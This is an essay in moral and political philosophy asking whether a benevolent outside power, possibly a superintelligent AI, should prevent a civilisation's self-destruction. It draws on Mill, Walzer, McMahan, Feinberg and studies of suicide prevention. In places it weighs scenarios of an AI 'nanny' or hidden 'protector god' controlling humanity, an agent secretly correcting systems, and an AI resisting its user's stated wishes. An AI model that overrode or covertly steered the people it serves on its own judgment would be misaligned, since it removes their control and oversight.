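# Should a benevolent power stop a civilisation from destroying itself?

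## The question and four cases to test it on

Whether a benevolent power should stop a civilisation from destroying itself is a question in moral and political philosophy. The power is an outsider that wishes the civilisation well and can prevent the catastrophe. It might be a god, an alien society or a superintelligent machine, and it must choose whether to intervene. A foreign state that could end another country's civil war faces a smaller version of the same choice.

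Respect for a civilisation gives an outside power reason both to leave it alone and to step in. A people has a claim to run its own life, mistakes included, and a stranger who overrules it treats it as a ward. But the people on the planet also have a claim not to die, and they can't govern themselves if they are dead. The philosopher Jeff McMahan (1996), in *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination*, found the same conflict in humanitarian intervention, where foreign states use force to protect people from their own government. Some observers had described the traditional rule against it as a preference for order over justice. McMahan thought this was incomplete, since the rule also protects a people's right to shape its collective life, and so the conflict is partly one "between competing demands of justice". If that is correct, neither side can win simply by invoking respect, and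 each has to say whom it respects and which of their claims.

Versions of the question appear in four separate literatures. Theologians have long had to explain why a good and all-powerful God lets people do dreadful things, and many reply that God values human freedom. The philosopher James Sterba rejects that reply for the worst evils. In international law, some writers on just war defended a right of European states to punish peoples of the New World for breaking natural law. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel answered that no state may interfere in another's government, and Michael Walzer has given the best-known modern defence of non-intervention. Science fiction has the Prime Directive of *Star Trek*, which forbids meddling with less developed civilisations, and Jack Williamson's story *With Folded Hands*, in which robots shield people from every harm and leave them no liberty.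 (The astronomer John Ball proposed a real hypothesis in 1973 that aliens may be watching Earth and deliberately keeping away.) The newest literature is about superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a proposal for what such a machine should aim at, Yudkowsky (2004) wanted humankind never to hand its destiny to "an external god", though he added that this would still be better than being dead. In 2011 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested building an "AI Nanny" to keep the planet under control while humanity worked out what future it wanted. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarised twelve futures imagined by the physicist Max Tegmark, including one with a "protector god" that hides so well that many people doubt it exists, and one where humanity kills itself off before anyone builds a superintelligence. *Positive Alignment* (2026) takes up the problem at the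 scale of one person, considering when an AI system may resist what its user says they want for the sake of that user's longer-term flourishing.

### The terms

McMahan defines intervention as an outsider's use of coercion, compulsion or manipulation to bring about or prevent a change in what a state does. A parent who threatens to spank a child for leaving the bedroom is using coercion, which leaves the child some choice, whereas locking the door is compulsion. Manipulation is done without the target's knowledge, as when one state bribes another's officials or plants agents who dictate what its newspapers print. Intervention requires intent but not success, so a power that tries to stop a war and fails has intervened, while one whose passing ships happen to frighten a government out of a war has not. Advice and warnings do not count, so an outsider can tell people a great deal without intervening.

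McMahan also excludes the defence of one state against another's attack, so shielding a country from its neighbour's missiles is not intervention in the ordinary sense. That exclusion makes good sense among states, but it fits less well when we are considering the population of a whole planet, because the attacker and the victim then belong to the same civilisation. A wider use of "intervention" that includes such defence is better for that case, though an agent that shoots down a missile can fairly reply that it was defending somebody.

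Intervention threatens self-determination, a word McMahan uses to separate three things. A group may have its own state (statehood), it may control the parts of its common life that matter most to its identity and flourishing (internal control), or all its members may be able to take part in governing it (democracy). A village, for example, could have a council but find that the county rewrites every decision, or it could run its own school and common land without a council. It could also run them through three old families or by a vote of every adult. The Czechs and Poles of the Cold War were like the village with the overruled council, because they had states but the Soviet Union controlled them. McMahan treats internal control as the core of self-determination. It comes in degrees, and a people can have it under a government that nobody elected.

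Self-determination is not important for every group. McMahan's counterexamples are left-handed people, yesterday's customers of the local record store, and the citizens of Sweden and Japan taken together. None of these is a collective "self", because the members lack the shared culture or political commitments, and the wish to live a common life, that would make it important for them to govern themselves as a unit. It is far from obvious whether the whole population of a planet has enough of this, and humanity may be more like the citizens of Sweden and Japan together than those of Sweden alone.

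Paternalism is interference with people for their own good. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the only reason for the act is a belief that it will benefit the person or promote their interests. Laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets are an example. Soft paternalists would override a choice only if it is not properly voluntary. John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to walk onto a damaged bridge, whom bystanders cannot warn. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows of the danger, and would let go if he knows and still wants to cross. A hard paternalist would, at least sometimes, stop him even then.

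Mill also thought that people should not be free to sell themselves into slavery, because that one choice would end their freedom to make others. Extinction would end that freedom too, so the rescuer can appeal to freedom as well as welfare. The argument from freedom may not carry over, though, because extinction leaves nobody to live without freedom as a slave does.

The last term is irreversible catastrophe, a loss from which the civilisation can never recover. A fire that destroys the only photographs of a grandmother may do less damage than a flooded cellar, but the damage is permanent. Extinction is the clearest large-scale case. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, adds two others: an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and an inescapable dystopia. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives more specific examples: a nuclear war whose survivors live at subsistence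 level and never rebuild an advanced society, a totalitarian regime that takes permanent control of the world, and climate change that permanently and massively lowers the number of people the Earth can support.

Two difficulties that Greaves discusses also apply to the outside agent. The first is that nobody can know at the time whether a catastrophe is permanent. An onlooker who sees a tyranny take over the world may be nearly sure that it will last for ever, but there is some chance that it will fall within a generation. The same uncertainty applies to most collapses, so the agent has to act on a forecast. The second is that calling something a catastrophe involves a judgement. Every species ends at some point, if only with the heat death of the universe, so the worry is about ending too early, and philosophers disagree about how bad even that would be. Someone who adds up the welfare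 of everyone who will ever live sees an enormous loss, while someone who thinks it far more urgent to reduce suffering than to increase happiness may see none.

### One planet, four endings

Imagine a planet of a few billion people. It has several countries, two of them with large nuclear arsenals, and enough trade, science and common institutions to count as a single civilisation. An outside agent has watched it for a century. The agent means well, wants nothing from the planet, and could stop almost anything that happens there with little effort or loss. It has tried warnings, or a warning would come too late.

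This set-up removes many of the objections to real interventions. McMahan lists many, including that states mostly intervene for their own ends, exploit their advantage once they are in, and risk a wider war when other powers respond. The imagined agent has no such ends and no rivals, and there is no society of states for its example to unsettle. The remaining objection is that the agent would be taking over a people's right to direct its own life. The agent is not all-knowing, however, and can misread what it sees.

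The planet might end because of a false alarm. A faulty sensor reports incoming missiles, the officers on duty believe it, the president has eleven minutes to decide, and the country launches everything it has. Nobody wanted a war. Yudkowsky illustrates this gap between what people decide and what they want with a toy example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't help him much. The president is in the same position as Fred, or as Mill's man at the bridge, and an agent that disabled the missiles in flight would seem to be practising soft paternalism at most. That description fits less well when the country under attack fires back, because its leaders are right that missiles are on their way. Both countries also spent decades keeping their arsenals ready to launch within minutes, while many of their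 citizens predicted an accident like this.

In an imposed war, one government starts the war on purpose, and most of its own people and most people elsewhere oppose it but cannot prevent it. McMahan thinks it absurd to describe a government that wrongly harms its citizens as a single self harming itself, because that takes the fiction of a collective self too literally. Disarming this government would not be paternalistic either, just as officials who stop a factory from polluting the air are not protecting its owners from themselves. Yet someone who cares about self-determination has reason to be uneasy. The agent must judge what "most people" want on a planet where it has no vote, and it takes on a good deal of authority if it disarms governments whenever it finds them at odds with their citizens.

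In slow ruin, nobody intends the harm and no single decision causes it. Over two centuries, everybody burns, fishes, drains and clears a little more than the planet can replace. Each person gains from their own share and loses from everyone else's. Most of them understand roughly where this is heading, and none of them wants it. Restraining any one person would not be paternalism, because that person's share harms others, but restraining the whole civilisation, treated as one agent, would be. It would resemble a seat-belt law, which Dworkin thinks people might agree to if they know that they tend to undervalue the future. A benevolent power could deal with missiles in an afternoon, but to halt slow ruin by force it would have to limit what billions of people eat, build and burn, possibly for generations. Yudkowsky makes the general point that ruling out a narrow range of possible futures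 takes less influence than steering people into one. A false alarm needs only that smaller influence, while stopping slow ruin may require something much closer to government.

In the agreed ending, everyone on the planet decides, freely and with good information, to have no more children, so there is nobody to restrain. *A thought experiment that questions the moral importance of creating happy lives* (Vinding, 2022) describes a very similar world. Its people are no worse off for being childless, robots without feelings look after them in old age, and they regard a peaceful extinction as the best or least bad outcome. Vinding, who prioritises reducing suffering, then adds a button that would force them to procreate and so create a vast, happy population. Those who think it very important to create happy lives must either press the button against the will of every living person or accept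 that countless happy generations cannot outweigh the preferences of one generation.

Some would press the button, or at least be tempted to. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that, on utilitarian principles, a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable crime. Others doubt that there is any wrong to prevent. *Would Human Extinction Be Morally Wrong?* (2014) concludes that moral philosophy has not yet offered a promising explanation of why extinction through the end of reproduction would be wrong. If the agent pressed the button for the sake of the unborn, it could not defend this as paternalism, because Dworkin's definition requires that the people it forces be the people it hopes to benefit. It would have to claim that lives that do not yet exist, or the continuation of the civilisation, can outweigh what everyone alive has chosen.

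## The case for leaving a people to its own development

The case for leaving a people alone owes most to John Stuart Mill and Michael Walzer, who were writing about tyranny and civil war rather than extinction. So we need to see what their arguments depend on before asking whether they still hold for a people about to die.

### Why freedom given by others may not last

In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), Mill argued that, as a general rule, a free country should not send its army to help another people overthrow their own rulers. He had no sympathy for the rulers, and thought that a government that needs foreign troops to make its citizens obey ought not to exist. He objected because he worried about what would happen to the people after their rescue.

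Mill starts from the fact that free institutions, such as an elected parliament, last only as long as enough citizens will defend them against whoever commands the treasury and the army. He thought the only reliable sign that a people has enough such citizens is that they will brave labour and danger to free themselves. A people willing to do this can usually defeat rulers who have only domestic support. If they are unwilling, a foreign army can set up a parliament for them, but within a few years or even months a general or group of conspirators will abolish it, or find it more convenient to keep it as an empty form.

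Mill considered the obvious reply that people who have only lived under a tyrant have had no chance to learn how to be free, so somebody has to free them first. He agreed that this would settle the matter if intervention could really make them free. But he thought people learn to be free mainly by fighting for it. They grow attached to what they have made sacrifices for, and a long shared struggle teaches them to put their country's interest above their own. Similarly, tenants who spend three years forcing a landlord to replace the boiler get to know one another and the law, and they keep an eye on the new boiler. If a charity's lawyer gets it replaced in a week, they have heat sooner but may not know what to do when it next breaks.

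This is largely a prediction. Mill wrote that such help can "seldom" be right, but he would not say never. He also admitted that peoples who win their own freedom sometimes lose it again. He gave a few examples rather than a survey, so a good track record for real interventions would count against him.

Mill's exceptions follow from the same reasoning. When a foreign power is holding a people down, their defeat doesn't show how much they love liberty. In 1849 the Hungarians seemed likely to win their war against Austria until Russia sent an army to help the Austrians. Mill thought it would have been honourable for Britain to announce that it would help the Hungarians if Russia helped Austria, since this would only have restored a balance that an outsider had upset. He also accepted that neighbours may step into a long civil war and demand a fair compromise if neither side can win soon, or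 if the winner could end the war only by crushing the loser. An outside agent watching two nuclear powers could find this second exception useful, because it lets an outsider stop the fighting without taking a side.

Mill limited this protection to "civilized" nations, such as those of Christian Europe. He wrote that peoples he called barbarians had no rights as a nation except to treatment that would fit them to become one as soon as possible, though ordinary morality between individuals still applied to them. An outside agent a thousand years ahead of the planet could class everyone on it as barbarians, and would have more excuse than a Victorian had. If the doctrine allows that, it protects nobody from a sufficiently advanced power.

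### What an outsider cannot know

Walzer's version makes no such exclusion. Mill had mostly asked whether foreign help would do any good, but Walzer asks whose decision it is, so his argument doesn't depend on a prediction. He set it out in his book *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) and defended it in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) against four critics who thought it gave too much protection to tyrants.

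He starts from the community rather than its government. Over generations, people who share a history work out how to live together and govern themselves. Each of them has a right to live in such a community and to express its culture through institutions its members have developed among themselves. Communal integrity is this individual right viewed at the level of the group, and an outsider who replaces the institutions violates it, however kind the intention. The citizens have obligations to one another but none to the government, which is only their instrument.

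Foreigners are badly placed to judge whether a government represents its people, because they haven't lived through the country's quarrels and can't tell which resentments run deep and which are habit. Walzer argues that they therefore have to presume a certain "fit" between the community and its government, meaning that the people are living by their own traditions rather than under a gang ruling for its own benefit.

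The presumption applies only to foreigners. Citizens may have every right to overthrow a government that foreign armies must leave alone. Richard Wasserstrom, one of the four critics, asked how an attack aimed narrowly at a tyrant could take anything from people who had already lost their rights to that tyrant. Walzer answered that it takes away their decision about whether and when to revolt. They are free not to rebel, whether because they expect to lose, find the government bearable, or feel loyal to its leaders, and a foreign army overrules that choice.

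Walzer illustrates this with Nicaragua. In August and September 1978 the Sandinista rebels lost a first round of civil war against the Somoza government. Over the next months they regrouped, rearmed and negotiated a broader alliance, which required fairly explicit commitments about the regime they would build. They won in the summer of 1979. David Luban, another of the critics, thought that foreigners should have rescued them in 1978. In Walzer's view, a rescue would have ended the bargaining early, and the foreign power would have settled the form of the new regime with whichever rebels it liked best. The Nicaraguans formed their own government, though they had to go through a second round of fighting to do it.

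Walzer allows three exceptions to non-intervention. Foreigners may help a nation that is in active revolt against a state that rules it as part of an empire or a multinational state. They may counter another power's intervention in a civil war. And they may stop a government that is massacring or enslaving its own people. In 1980 he added the expulsion of very large numbers of people to this third exception. When India invaded what is now Bangladesh in 1971, it could have cited either the tens of thousands of people murdered or the millions of refugees. "Ordinary" oppression does not justify intervention, because most states in history have been oppressive by democratic standards, and their own people have not usually judged them by those standards. Murder, slavery and mass expulsion are different, because even an outsider who knows little about a country's history can safely assume that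 at least the victims condemn them.

*A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (2009) points out that liberals defend secure borders because peoples need them to learn to govern themselves, and that the belief in human dignity behind this defence can also justify crossing a border. It is less clear whether self-determination still counts when someone does cross. McMahan takes the exception for massacre to mean that it still counts but the atrocity outweighs it, which is why the atrocity has to be so terrible. Walzer's wording in 1980 suggests that there is nothing to outweigh, because when a government massacres its people, we should assume either that the government doesn't fit the community or that there is no community. On that reading, an outside agent who stopped a government from burning its own citizens to death would not be overriding their self-determination.

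### A chemical in the water supply

Walzer invents a case to test whether communal integrity matters apart from the horrors of war. Revolutionaries come to power in a country called Algeria, promising a secular democracy with equal rights. Their revolution instead produces a military dictatorship and a religious "republic" that brutally represses its opponents and returns women to the authority of men. Yet the regime has deep roots in Algerian history and religion. The Swedish government has a chemical that, if added to Algeria's water supply, would turn every Algerian into a Swedish-style social democrat. It would erase their own political and religious culture, leave them with no sense of loss, and give them the knowledge, ability and will to build a state that respects everyone's rights. Walzer assumes that his readers much prefer Swedish social democracy, but he is certain that the Swedes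 should not use the chemical.

Most of the usual objections to intervention don't apply in this case. There is no war that might do more harm than good, the Swedes lose no soldiers, and nobody in Algeria misses the old ways. Mill's worry doesn't apply either, because the new citizens would want their freedom and know how to keep it. If using the chemical is still wrong, the reason must be something other than bloodshed, expense, failure or grief. Walzer argues that the Algerians' religion and politics are values for them, even though no individual Algerian chose them from a set of alternatives, and that a foreigner's better values can't override them. He accepts the odd consequence that the Algerians have a right to a state that violates their rights, because that is the only kind they are likely to call their own.

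Most readers will probably agree with Walzer's verdict, but they can reject his explanation. The chemical changes people's minds without their consent. Slipping it to a single Algerian student in Stockholm would still be monstrous, though it would hardly damage the integrity of Algeria. Walzer's case therefore mixes an offence against the community with an offence against each person in it, and the second may account for most of the reader's objection. A cleaner test would change the regime's power without altering anyone's mind. If the Swedes could make every gun and prison lock in Algeria fail overnight, many people who reject the chemical would hesitate to condemn them, and some would approve.

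Another difficulty is that the word "fit" is ambiguous in Walzer's article, as Beitz (2009) found in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited*. Walzer first treats fit as something that outsiders must presume, then as the standard that makes a state legitimate, and later as a fact that can be true even of an objectively illegitimate state. The Algerian regime fits in this last sense because it grew out of the country's culture, but we can infer little from that about whether the women living under it would choose to keep it. Walzer imagines a feminist movement in Algeria, and says that foreigners can't judge its strength and must wait until it can transform the country's politics by its own efforts.

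Of the outside agent's options, editing a warlike people into a peaceful one is most like using the chemical, while disabling missiles in flight is more like jamming the guns. The cases also differ in what happens if the outsider does nothing, because the Algerians go on arguing, and perhaps in forty years the feminists win, but a nuclear war of extinction leaves nobody to continue any political argument.

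### A right to do wrong

Saying that a people has a right to a bad regime implies that there can be a right to do wrong. In 1981 the philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued that such a right is not contradictory, because "right" can mean either a liberty or a claim-right. A liberty to do something is the absence of a duty not to do it, while a claim-right gives other people a duty not to interfere. A man who refuses out of spite to visit his dying brother does wrong, so he has no moral liberty to stay away, but he has a claim-right to do so because other people have a duty not to force him to go.

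A Pomona College outline of Waldron's article separates a weak claim, that there can be rights of this kind, from a strong one, that given the nature of rights there must be. The weak claim is hard to deny after a case like the brother's. *Rights to Do Wrong*, a set of class notes from the same college, supports the strong claim by arguing that making the right choice loses some of its value if the wrong one is impossible. Similarly, one could say that if an outside agent always prevented a planet's wars, its peoples could take little credit for being at peace.

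*Revisiting the Right to Do Wrong* (2017) disputes this. Some permissible acts are morally better than others, so people can make morally significant choices and develop their characters without being entitled to do wrong. For example, a rich woman who may permissibly give away either a tenth or half of her income faces a morally significant choice. People can also shape who they are by choosing between options that are morally on a par, such as becoming a nurse or a cellist. On this view, the persistent feeling that people have a right to do wrong comes from a principle of caution about interfering. That principle would be enough to rule out most interference in people's lives, but an outside agent who was very sure of the facts and could act very precisely would have less reason to hold back.

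Even if Waldron is right, he shows only that an act's being wrong doesn't by itself mean someone may stop it. He doesn't show which wrongs people have a right to commit. The man has a right to stay away from his brother's bedside, but not to go there and smother him.

### Whose self-determination?

The critics shared the complaint that Walzer protects states at the expense of the people in them. In *Just War and Human Rights*, Luban rejected the idea that all states have a duty not to intervene in one another's affairs. He proposed that a war is just if it defends "socially basic" human rights without doing disproportionate harm. These are the rights to security and subsistence, which mean roughly being safe from attack and having enough to live on. A war to prevent a people's extinction would easily meet this standard.

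Walzer replied by asking who would hold this licence. In practice it would go to foreign officials, and perhaps one day to global bureaucrats. But as he understands rights, they determine who gets to decide. If I have a right to choose my religion, a well-meaning official doesn't get to choose it for me, even if the official would choose better. The same goes for a people and its institutions. He also thought that human rights are enforceable only inside political communities that have come to recognise them, though he seems to have moved from that position later. Beitz quotes him suggesting in 2004 that we might see humanitarian intervention as the first example of the global enforcement of human rights.

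Luban, in *The Romance of the Nation State*, answered that the unified nation is a myth that glosses over class conflict, violence and repression. Whether or not that answer works for Nicaragua, it is very hard to reject for a whole planet. Walzer himself described the globe as a community of nations and not of humanity. He thought that politics depends on shared history and accepted conventions, and is hardly conceivable on a global scale. If he is right, the planet has very little of the communal integrity that its countries have. A war in which one country destroys another is then not part of any single people's development, so a stranger who prevents it is not interrupting such a development.

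Charles Beitz originally objected that modern countries are too dependent on one another to count as separate arenas of political development. Walzer conceded that no country had ever been perfectly enclosed, but pointed to Yugoslavia, Cuba and Iran as places where local decisions had changed the country's course. Beitz's objection hardly applies to a planet whose only neighbour is a silent observer, since such a planet is about as enclosed as anything could be, although it lacks most of the community that Walzer also wanted.

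Gerald Doppelt, the remaining critic, asked why anyone should call the outcome of a civil war "self-determination" if it reflects only which side had more military force. Walzer answered that soldiers come from families, villages and classes, and won't fight for long, or with discipline, for a regime that has no social support. His answer is plausible for a war that lasts two years, when thousands of conscripts have to keep turning up, but it fails for the imposed war. There, a government needs only a few officers to obey it for half an hour, so the launch of the missiles is almost no evidence of what the country wanted.

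That also affects how the agent should interpret an appeal for help. Walzer distrusts such appeals because he thinks rebels who have most of their people behind them rarely need a foreign army, so asking for one shows they are weak at home. Vattel generally opposed interference but, according to Beitz, held that a state might be justified in intervening when an oppressed people asks for help, because the request shows that the unity of the state has dissolved. Vattel's view suits the imposed war better. Nobody can organise a popular uprising in an hour, so if millions of people beg a stranger to stop a launch that is an hour away, their failure to stop it themselves doesn't show that they lack popular support.

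McMahan's objection is more basic than these because it concerns what self-determination covers. A person's right to autonomy mainly covers choices that affect that person, and it is limited by the rights and interests of others. It also covers some choices that harm others. A parent may punish a child too harshly and still be within her rights, but the neighbours may step in if the punishment is severe enough. McMahan sees no reason why a people should have a wider right than a person. Yet Walzer's theory protects almost anything a government does to its own citizens short of massacre, enslavement or mass expulsion. Everyone would agree that self-determination was no excuse if the victims lived across a border, and McMahan asks why it should be an excuse when they live inside it.

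McMahan suspects that the theory seems plausible mainly because it is about war. Armies do so much damage that perhaps only an atrocity could justify sending one. That is a good reason to keep armies at home, but it is unrelated to self-determination and would not apply to an agent who could disarm a government without hurting anyone. Walzer could answer that using the Swedish chemical involves no army and is still wrong. But the chemical rewrites people's minds, which is a separate wrong, so the example doesn't refute McMahan's suspicion.

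McMahan also doubts that fighting without foreign help gives each group its fair weight. The Serbs of Bosnia were a minority, but weapons left behind by the Yugoslav territorial army and support from Serbia gave them far more power than their numbers would suggest. He then imagines two communities, the Alphas and the Betas, who live intermingled in Gamma and are at war for control of the whole territory. The Alphas want to absorb the Betas or make them second-class citizens, while the Betas would respect the Alphas' culture. The Alphas, the Betas and the whole population of Gamma might each claim self-determination, but the whole population has the weakest claim, because its members share no identity and have no wish to live together. An outsider who helped the Betas could therefore be promoting self-determination on balance, since only a Beta victory would leave both communities with a good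 measure of it. The two nuclear powers on our planet are in a similar position. Each is much more of a "self" than the two combined, so if one is about to destroy the other, concern for self-determination gives the agent a reason to stop it.

### Can a people end its own history?

Mill defends a people's chance to learn to be free through struggle, and Walzer a community's chance to work out its institutions over generations. Both processes take time, so it isn't obvious that either man has given a reason to permit an act of self-destruction that would end them for ever.

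Mill values the struggle for the citizens it produces, so his reasoning gives the agent no reason to let missiles launched on a false alarm wipe everyone out. But it does bear on how the agent should act. If the agent brings the missiles down in full view, the survivors will know how close they came and may take their arsenals off alert, whereas they will go on trusting their sensors if the agent secretly corrects every faulty one for a century.

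Mill's argument is much stronger when the ruin is slow. Suppose the agent enforces a limit on how much everyone may fish and burn. The planet recovers, but its people have learned to obey a limit rather than set one, so they may return to their old habits if the agent leaves. A civilisation that worked out its own treaties, after some bad decades, would have institutions its people cared about. Walzer would also worry about power on this scale. If a power that governs the whole planet turns brutal, people have no other country to flee to, or even to look to as an example of how things could be different. These are good reasons for the agent to hold back, but only while the people can still recover without help.

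Walzer's own exceptions cover much of the rest. He writes that breaking into a community is a loss to its members unless it rescues them from massacre, enslavement or expulsion. He doesn't mention wars of extinction, but a government that starts one kills more of its citizens than any massacre would, and the agent can safely assume that they object. The false alarm fits the list less well, because nobody intends to kill their own people. But communal integrity protects the institutions a community has worked out for itself, so it gives hardly any reason to leave a sensor fault alone.

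The best reply for leaving a people alone is that a right to shape one's history includes the right to end it. McMahan, despite his criticisms, comes close to the premise this reply needs. He writes that when people share a collective identity and their collective future is at stake, it is their right to shape that future as they see fit, and he does not require that the future be long. A novelist who is entitled to write a book is entitled to decide where it ends, and a reader who forced her to add chapters would be taking control of the book from her. Communities also sometimes end through their members' choices, as when a monastery stops accepting novices or the parents in a valley stop teaching their children the old language. Outsiders may regret this, but few would think they had the right to forbid it.

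This reply is strong in the agreed ending. There are no victims to condemn what is happening, and a button that forced people to have children would come close to the enslavement that Walzer counts as grounds for rescue. It is also hard to say that the agent would be defending the civilisation itself. An essay in *Renovatio*, a journal of Zaytuna College, discusses what it could mean for a state, as distinct from its people, to have a right to exist. Such a right would seem to mean that when a state ceases to exist, someone has wronged it. If that is hard to believe of a state whose citizens are all unharmed, it is no easier to believe of a civilisation.

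Walzer traces the moral force of communal integrity to the rights of people now alive, so an agent who wanted to keep the childless planet going would need another theory to justify it. He does say that a community rests on a contract among "the living, the dead, and those who are yet to be born", and that no single generation ever entirely works out its political forms. Taken literally, this would mean that the last generation was ending something it shared with others, but Walzer calls the contract a metaphor.

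The reply depends on everyone having agreed. If one in ten people on the childless planet wants children, they can have them without taking much from anybody, and history will continue through their descendants. If the majority tried to sterilise them, the agent would have victims to defend. If the same majority voted to end the civilisation with nuclear weapons, the minority would die too. The majority could not call this self-determination, just as the man at the hospital could not call smothering his brother a private matter.

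## When a civilisation's self-destruction counts as its own choice

A civilisation can claim a right to destroy itself only if it has chosen to. Philosophers have worked out what makes a choice genuine mostly by thinking about individuals about to harm themselves. Their answers are a good place to start, but a civilisation differs from a person in ways that matter a great deal.

### The bridge and the slave contract

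The man at the damaged bridge comes from Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a book about how far a society may control its own members. Mill's rule is that society may force an adult to act, or stop him from acting, only to prevent harm to other people. His own good is a reason to argue or plead with him, but not to force him. Mill thought that seizing the man at the bridge, though done for his own good, hardly infringes his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and the man doesn't want to end up in the river.

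Mill was thinking of a bridge that will certainly give way. If it only might, he thought nobody but the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Perhaps his daughter is ill on the other side. Bystanders should then warn him and let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly. Most threats to a civilisation are dangers rather than certainties, so an outside agent guided by Mill may have to settle for a warning more often than the bridge example suggests, at least when the risk falls only on the people who choose to run it.

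Mill also agreed with the law in England, and in most other countries he called civilised, that a contract to sell oneself into slavery is void. We leave people's voluntary choices alone, he reasoned, out of regard for their liberty, and because choosing something is evidence that the chooser finds it desirable or at least endurable. A man who sells himself gives up all later use of his liberty, which defeats the purpose of letting him choose. And once he can't leave, his remaining a slave is no longer evidence that he finds it endurable.

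The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads Mill's argument against voluntary slavery as a case for restricting a person's autonomy in the short run to protect it in the long run. If that were the whole argument, it would seem to forbid every voluntary death and every voluntary extinction too. Mill noticed that his reasons were "evidently of far wider application" than slavery, but he thought the necessities of life limited them, because we constantly have to agree to give up some freedom.

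Mill would have let a man obey another man from morning to night, but he wanted no court to send him back if he walked out. An outside power that copied this policy would let a people agree on its own end, but it would protect anyone who changed their mind, whatever they had signed. Mill doubted that any agreement, except those about money, should leave people no liberty at all to withdraw, and it is hard to see why a pact to die together should be an exception.

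### How voluntary is voluntary enough?

After a death, nobody can see how the person fares and infer that the choice was at least endurable, so any judgement must rest on the quality of the choice itself. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg, a soft paternalist, examined that quality in detail in *Voluntariness and Assumptions of Risk* (1986), a chapter of his book *Harm to Self*. He asked when a dangerous choice is voluntary enough that other people must let it stand.

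Feinberg begins with a perfectly voluntary choice. The person who makes it is competent, which rules out infants and people who are insane or comatose. Nobody has coerced or manipulated the person, and the person is not mistaken about the facts or likely consequences. Nothing such as exhaustion, rage, drink, pain or severe time pressure is temporarily distorting the person's judgement. In most contexts, he suggests, what matters most is whether the choice faithfully expresses the person's settled values and preferences.

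Hardly any choice meets all of these conditions. Juries work to deadlines, and people with headaches can still choose to take an aspirin. Feinberg therefore requires a more voluntary choice when the conduct is riskier. He also requires one when the harm is harder to reverse, because a mistake about whether the person meant it can't then be corrected. If a man is about to put cherry jam on his toast thinking it is strawberry, a friend may tell him but should not grab the knife. If he is about to sprinkle arsenic on his eggs, the friend must stop him and find out whether he knows what it is.

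Extinction is completely irrevocable, so these rules set a very high standard for choosing it, but one that can be met. Feinberg thinks that once the man with the arsenic has shown that he knows what he is doing in the fullest sense, nobody may keep stopping him by force.

A voluntary choice can also be a foolish one. Feinberg defends the adventurer who prefers the present to the future and youth to old age. Others may think the adventurer reckless, but the choices are voluntary because they are in character. The people of a whole civilisation could likewise prefer three hundred brilliant, dangerous years to ten thousand careful ones. An outside agent might think this a terrible choice, but that wouldn't make it involuntary.

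A moving standard of proof could permit paternalism. If we ask for more proof whenever we dislike the outcome, we may be overruling people's values while claiming only to check their state of mind. To avoid this, Feinberg let the size and probability of the harm raise the standard, but not an outsider's opinion that the person's goal isn't worth the risk. This rule is hard to apply because someone has to decide how bad a death would be for a person who says it would not be bad at all, and Feinberg himself thought that some deaths do little harm to the one who dies.

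Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, objects that Feinberg protects voluntary choices too strictly. A right protects an interest, and some interferences damage that interest much more than others. A seat-belt rule and a theocracy that prescribes almost every choice in life are both paternalistic, but the theocracy is far more restrictive. When the good at stake for a person is enormous and the interference is slight, Arneson thinks it is fanaticism to insist on the right. That view is attractive for an agent that could save billions of people by disabling some missiles. It gives much less support for intervening on the childless planet, because making people bear and raise children is clearly not a slight interference.

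### What became of people who were stopped

Under soft paternalism, a bystander should stop a suicidal person at least long enough to learn whether the wish to die is settled. A 1978 follow-up by the American researcher Richard Seiden is some evidence of how often it is. It covered 515 people whom others had stopped from killing themselves, many of them years earlier. About 94 per cent were still alive or had died of natural causes.

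Later work on a wider group found similar results. In *Suicide mortality after a nonfatal suicide attempt*, Demesmaeker, Chazard and colleagues (2022) pooled 41 studies of people who had survived an attempt. They estimated that 2.8 per cent died by suicide within one year, 5.6 per cent within five and 7.4 per cent within ten. The ten-year figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 10 per cent, and the rates varied widely with age and psychiatric diagnosis. More than a third of the ten-year total fell in the first year, but the risk doesn't disappear after that. *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt* followed 98 people for 37 years, and 13 of them died by suicide.

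Severe suicidal desire may pass much sooner than people suppose. *Mapping the timescale of suicidal thinking* (2023) found that it lasted 1.4 hours on average when researchers questioned people very often, compared with 9.5 hours when they did so at the usual intervals, and that intent passed sooner than desire. Evidence also suggests that people who meet an obstacle don't simply go elsewhere. *Impact of interventions at frequently used suicide locations on occurrence of suicides*, a review of 17 studies, found that deaths fell by about 91 per cent at places where the authorities had taken preventive measures. It found no evidence of a change at other sites, though the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest shift.

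Together, these studies are good evidence that an intention to die is often temporary and that delay saves lives. But some people in *Experiences of receiving a bystander intervention during a suicide attempt* still had suicidal thoughts and were unhappy that someone had stopped them, and some asked what right anybody had to do so. Follow-ups also leave out everyone who died at the first attempt, and those people may have been more determined. Many survivors had treatment afterwards, so we can't tell from the numbers what delay alone would do.

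A later change of mind doesn't prove that the earlier choice was involuntary. Arneson gives the example of young smokers who know that older smokers tend to regret starting. Their choice can still be voluntary, because soft paternalists judge the quality of a choice at the time it is made. The smokers' later regret, or a rescued person's later gratitude, is at most a clue that something was wrong with the original choice.

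Above all, we can learn very little from these studies about considered decisions. A woman with a terminal illness who has talked over her wishes with her family for a year is unlikely to turn up in a sample of people stopped in a crisis. If one person in fifty in such a sample had a settled and well-informed wish to die, we could hardly tell from the averages. Nor can we learn from these studies how often a civilisation would change its mind, because nobody has a sample of rescued civilisations.

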